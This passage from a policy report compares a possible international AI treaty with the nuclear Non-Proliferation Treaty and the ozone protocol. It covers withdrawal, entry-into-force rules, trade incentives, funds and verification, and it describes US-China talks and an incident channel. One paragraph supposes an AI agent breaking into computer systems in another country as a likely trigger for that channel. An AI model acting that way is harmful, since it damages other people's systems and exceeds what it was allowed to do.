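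A short notice period makes the agreement easier to sign, but a party that wants to race ahead would have to wait only four months. The five-year term has a similar weakness, because companies could prepare for the day the limits ended. The NPT had a better safeguard against expiry. Article X let a majority of the parties decide how long to extend the treaty after its first 25 years, so no single government could make it lapse. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could use a similar rule, although a majority could not prevent the United States or China from withdrawing.

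Agreements between two powers are particularly fragile. The United States left a treaty with Moscow limiting missile defences in 2002 and one banning medium-range missiles in 2019, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons has expired. If the United States and China were the only members of an AI agreement, either could end it by leaving. With more members, it would legally remain in force if one left, but the others might not keep to strict limits for long.

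### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun talks on AI but are far from drafting a treaty. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the Trump administration's name for talks on advanced AI, and to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called it an important pathway for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), a description that does not commit China to limiting AI.

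On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing AI models before release and for keeping them under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the talks would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, during a regional summit on 18 and 19 November.

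By the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and China had announced only plans for talks and for the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country would be a likely trigger.

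If Triolo is right, the channel could be useful even without a treaty, because it would give both governments a reason to require incident reports at home. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, was more cautious. He told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China believes it can catch up.

Washington and Moscow also began with a modest step, a hotline set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and finished the NPT five years later. Scher and colleagues propose starting with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication, notice of large training runs and trials of verification would follow, and only then a full treaty. The incident channel would be a small part of the second stage, and the two governments have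 not announced the first stage's promise on cyberattacks.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The most important difference is whom the rules restrict. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT, kept their own arsenals and asked other countries to renounce nuclear weapons, which most of them did not have. The United States and China could write a similar AI treaty, keeping frontier AI for themselves and denying it to others. That might reduce misuse elsewhere, but it would not protect anyone from an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory. The treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own weapons are a closer comparison, and several of those have ended.

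Inspectors can also tell peaceful nuclear activity from weapons work more easily than they could tell safe uses of AI from dangerous ones. They can let a reactor run while checking that nobody diverts its fuel, but the same AI model might help one person repair a computer network and another attack it. AI's usefulness makes access to it a more valuable reward for joining than access to nuclear technology was, but it also means that every party gives up more by accepting limits.

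AI materials are also harder to control than nuclear ones. Hatz reports that several researchers would treat AI chips as the equivalent of uranium because few companies make them and inspectors can count them. But chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and the nuclear field has no equivalent of a published model that anyone can copy. Baker, one of the researchers in the review, thinks verification could still be manageable if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods early. This approach would work better for preventing new training than for controlling models already in circulation.

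The politics also differ, because governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI. Hatz also notes that governments agreed on the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima but do not agree on AI's risks. She mainly argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

An AI convention could copy the NPT's procedure more easily than its inspections or its bargain, because a joint draft, open accession and an entry-into-force threshold that includes the leading powers do not depend on the technology. But France and China did not join until 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect. If the next most capable AI developer stayed outside an AI convention for even a few years, it could build what the convention was meant to prevent.

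## The ozone treaty: rules that gave outsiders a reason to join

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. These chemicals destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. China joined within two and a half years of the treaty taking effect, compared with 22 years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India followed a year later, and by 2009 every state was a party. Under the treaty's rules, staying out became a greater disadvantage with each state that joined. In 1990 the parties also agreed to create a fund, which began work in 1991, through which richer parties would help poorer ones pay for complying.

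### A small group's treaty, open to all

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the talks and runs the secretariat, and the UN Secretary-General is the depositary. But a few governments, including those of the United States, Canada and Norway, pressed hardest for cuts, while the European Community, a large exporter of CFCs, resisted them. Twenty-four states and the Community signed on 16 September 1987. Any other state could accede without an invitation, provided it also joined the 1985 framework convention on ozone. No state could make reservations to the treaty.

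Under Article 16, the Montreal Protocol needed only 11 acceptances to take effect, but they had to come from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. The low number let the treaty take effect early, and the two-thirds share meant that it would cover most of the market from the start. It took effect on 1 January 1989, by which time 29 states and the European Community had accepted it. Mexico was the first, three weeks before the United States.

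Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade with non-parties. According to UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons, the first chemicals the treaty covered, from non-parties starting in January 1990, and exports to non-parties starting in January 1993. A ban on importing products that contained these chemicals, such as refrigerators, was to follow. Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and could give no new subsidies or credits for building plants to make them in non-parties.

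The founders even considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. The parties concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI convention would have the same trouble banning films or software that outsiders had made with an untested model.

Under an exception in Article 4, a meeting of the parties may allow trade with a non-party that meets the treaty's limits and submits data to prove it. A government that disliked treaties could therefore avoid the trade restrictions by cutting its use of CFCs.

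Article 5 let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person delay the cuts for ten years, and producers in other parties could make a little extra to supply them. In the short run, joining therefore gave a poor country better access to CFCs. It could keep buying them through the 1990s, whereas a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers in 1993.

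Under Article 17, a state that joins late must immediately meet all the limits that already bind the founders, so it cannot get easier terms by waiting. An AI convention could copy this rule to stop governments from letting their companies race ahead for five years and then joining on a beginner's terms.

The parties can also tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without asking national parliaments again. Under Article 2(9), they first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries entitled to the delay and the other parties. The decision binds all parties, usually six months after the depositary announces it. The 1987 text required founders only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The parties changed this to a complete phase-out, and by 1996 the limit for richer countries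 was zero, apart from essential uses and some production for developing countries.

Adding a new chemical usually takes an amendment, which each state must ratify, and this is much slower than an adjustment. UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010) lists 196 parties to the protocol in October 2010, but only 165 that had accepted an amendment from 1999. In an AI convention, lowering a compute threshold would be the equivalent of an adjustment. The double majority would also give states without frontier developers more influence than they would have under the MIRI draft.

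### The incentive in numbers

The economist Scott Barrett, whose three kinds of public good appear earlier, has studied how trade measures change a state's reasons for joining a treaty. In an illustrative example much simpler than his models, ten equal states consider a treaty. Joining costs a state 5, and each state that joins gives all ten, members or not, a benefit of 1.

Suppose ten states can each pay 5 to join a treaty, and each state that joins brings a benefit of 1 to all ten. A state that joins alone gains 1 and pays 5, so it loses 4. If all ten join, each gains 10 and pays 5, so each is 5 better off than if none had joined. But if the other nine join, a state that stays out gets 9 without paying, while joining would leave it with only 5. Economists call a state that stays out and still benefits a free rider.

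Now suppose that each member's trade rules cost every outsider 1.

| Other states already in | Result of joining | Result of staying out, no trade rules | Result of staying out, with trade rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

In a group of ten states with trade rules, a state does better by joining once more than four others have joined. Each new member then makes staying out less attractive for the rest, until all ten have joined and no state is left to penalise. With fewer than four other members, a state does better outside. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe such a link between trade and a public good as, at best, a coordination game, in which each state's best choice depends on what the others do.

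The entry-into-force threshold gets states past this difficult start. If the treaty binds nobody until six states have accepted it, a government can ratify early without risking the loss of 4. Once six are in, each member is 1 better off. Without trade rules, membership would stop at six, because a seventh state would get 2 by joining and 6 by staying out. The founders would also be tempted to leave.

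Refusing to trade usually also hurts the state that refuses. If each member also lost 0.5 for every outsider, joining would be worthwhile only when at least six other states had joined, and the founders would need a higher threshold. Barrett argued in a 1998 article that cooperation is limited more by the difficulty of deterring free riders than by the difficulty of making members keep their promises. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) credited Montreal's success partly to credible sanctions. CFC producers in member states had reason to support an import ban because it removed competitors, so governments could be expected to enforce it.

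### China, India and the fund

The table below counts parties by the date they deposited their acceptance, from UNEP's list, and includes the European Community as one.

| End of year | Parties | Events during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | |
| 1989 | 52 | The treaty takes effect |
| 1990 | 65 | Import ban begins; parties agree on a fund |
| 1991 | 73 | China joins on 14 June |
| 1992 | 96 | India joins on 19 June |
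| 1993 | 130 | Export ban begins |
| 1995 | 150 | |
| 2000 | 174 | |
| 2005 | 189 | |
| 2009 | 196 | Every state is a party |

China had joined the framework convention in 1989 but stayed out of the protocol. China and India both wanted help with the cost of replacing CFCs, and the founders had good reason to provide it. The protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person would have let the two countries' roughly two billion people use about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. Outside the protocol they would have had no limit. Trade bans were also a weaker threat to countries whose home markets were large enough to support their own CFC factories.

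In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. It started with $160 million for three years, and they promised up to $80 million more if other developing countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind. Each of the two countries accepted the protocol on the same day as the London amendment, which put the fund into the treaty.

The example also shows why members can gain by paying another state to join. Suppose nine states have joined, but joining would cost the tenth 12 instead of 5. It would end up with −2, so it stays out despite the trade rules. Its membership would be worth 1 to each of the other nine. If each pays it a third of a unit, the tenth state receives 3 and ends up with 1, and the others still gain two-thirds each.

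The fund's rules limited the disputes that such payments cause. It pays only the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. Richer parties' contributions are based on the UN's scale for members' dues and must be additional to other aid. Rich and poor countries have balanced representation on the fund's executive committee.

It is hard to tell how many states joined because of trade rules and how many because of money. More joined in 1993, when the export ban began, than in any other year, but the London amendment had come into force a few months earlier. Five of that year's 34 new parties were states formed in the break-up of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. Egypt, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria had all accepted the treaty before the fund existed. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*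 gives Barrett's explanation that the refrigerant market open to outsiders shrank until states were all but forced to join. That fits an exporter such as South Korea, which joined in February 1992, better than it fits China or India.

*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game theory analysis, treats the ten-year delay as a cause of instability and argues that developing countries could have bargained for larger payments. The worry about the delay is reasonable, since a government could trade as a member for ten years and then leave when the cuts began. None did, probably because by then the fund was paying for the replacements and no countries remained outside the treaty to trade with.

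### What an AI convention could offer or withhold

The founders of an AI convention would need something that outsiders want and members can withhold. President Macron suggested market access at the Bridgetown summit, and there are several other options.

| Incentive | Who controls it | Position under trade law | Who would resent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to markets | Large economies, above all the EU, the United States and China | Defensible if the same tests apply to domestic companies | Governments whose developers have to pass the tests |
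| Chips and computing power | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Export bans need an exception, usually national security | China, and poorer countries short of chips |
| Advanced models | Mainly the United States and its companies | A security exception, or rules on services that vary by country | Allies who lose access |
| Testing capacity | Governments with AI institutes, and private evaluators | Little difficulty | Governments wary of foreign testers |
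| A fund | The donors | Little difficulty | Taxpayers in donor countries |

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid import and export bans and discrimination between trading partners, with exceptions that include measures to protect human life or national security. No country ever challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade bans at the WTO. The closest case concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against the ban in 1998, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. In 2001 they accepted a more flexible version, after the United States had seriously tried to negotiate with the others.

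That history favours an AI convention that any state can join. Founders who restricted trade with a state they had refused to admit would struggle to deny discriminating against it. An open convention with an exemption like the Montreal Protocol's, for outsiders that met the same requirements, would be much easier to defend.

Market access is the closest match to the Montreal Protocol. The European Union already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell general-purpose models there. Macron wanted access to depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles, but that condition would apply to companies, so OpenAI could sign to keep its European customers while the American government stayed out. To put pressure on governments as well, the founders could admit models only from member states, or from outsiders that had let independent evaluators test their models to the convention's standard.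 The founders should expect retaliation, since in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies.

Access to advanced chips would be a more powerful incentive, but the United States has already used much of that leverage by restricting sales to China since October 2022. China complained to the WTO that December. An existing restriction gives a government a new reason to join a treaty only if the founders offer to lift it in return. To bring in China this way, Washington would have to let its main rival buy the chips it has tried hardest to withhold. Chips might work better as an incentive for countries that the restrictions do not yet cover, such as a Gulf state planning large data centres.

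A government has already used access to advanced AI models to exclude outsiders. When the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the company had to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and said France would increase funding for its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* also reported his warning that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment.

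His response points to a danger that was smaller for the ozone negotiators. A country cut off from CFCs might build its own factory, but it could also switch to a safer chemical, which was what the founders wanted. A country cut off from American models would probably try to train its own, adding another developer for the convention to regulate. Access would therefore work better as a guaranteed reward, so that a party that met its duties could not lose the models over an unrelated quarrel with Washington.

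**Testing capacity** would be the easiest of the five to offer. At Bridgetown, Guterres wanted countries to be able to test AI safety in their local contexts, according to WAM (2026). A model that gives safe answers in English may give dangerous medical advice in Swahili, so Kenya would learn more from its own trained evaluators than from a certificate issued in London. The offer would be more valuable if every party accepted a recognised institute's results, because a developer in a small country could then test its model once and sell it in every party's market. China and the United States would gain less because they already have their own evaluators.

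The fund that Guterres proposed would mostly help countries to use AI. Its initial target of about $3 billion is many times what the ozone fund started with. Giving the money to every country would do little to increase a convention's membership. The founders could reserve part of it for parties and, as in Montreal, pay only the extra cost of the treaty's duties, such as salaries for evaluators, secure testing facilities and an office to receive incident reports. This might attract many African and Asian states, including members of the Shanghai organisation, but it would hardly affect China's decision. The ozone fund helped to persuade China because China was then a poor country that wanted a new technology.

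### Why ozone was easier

A small number of chemical companies made the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. Frontier AI also has few producers. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, dpa-AFX reported. But the owner of a leaking refrigerator has to go back to a supplier for more gas, whereas people can copy a published model without going back to its developer. Controls on producers would therefore have to work before a dangerous model was published.

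Chemical companies could also switch to selling replacements for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, was already working on them when it announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and the treaty gave companies confidence that customers would buy the replacements. A frontier AI developer has no equivalent product to switch to. It can sell a model that has passed its tests, but if a test reveals a danger that nobody can fix, the company loses the model and everything it spent on training.

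Governments could measure compliance too. The protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and scientists can check compliance independently by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Air samples cannot reveal a secret training run, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Barrett's view that free riding matters more than cheating may therefore not apply to AI.

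The United States also had more reason to act than the states in the example. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the health benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the cost even if other countries did nothing. No government has a comparable estimate for restraining frontier AI, and the Trump administration sees restraint mainly as helping China.

Cuts in CFCs add up, so the treaty could tolerate a few small outsiders while it grew, but protection from dangerous models depends more on the least careful country. The example also assumes ten equal states, and size matters. If the European Union, Canada, Japan and Britain founded an AI convention without the United States and China, each outsider could rely on the other's absence and on its own large market. The founders' trade rules might still change how American companies behaved in Europe, but the founders would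 suffer more than either outsider if they lost access to American models and chips.
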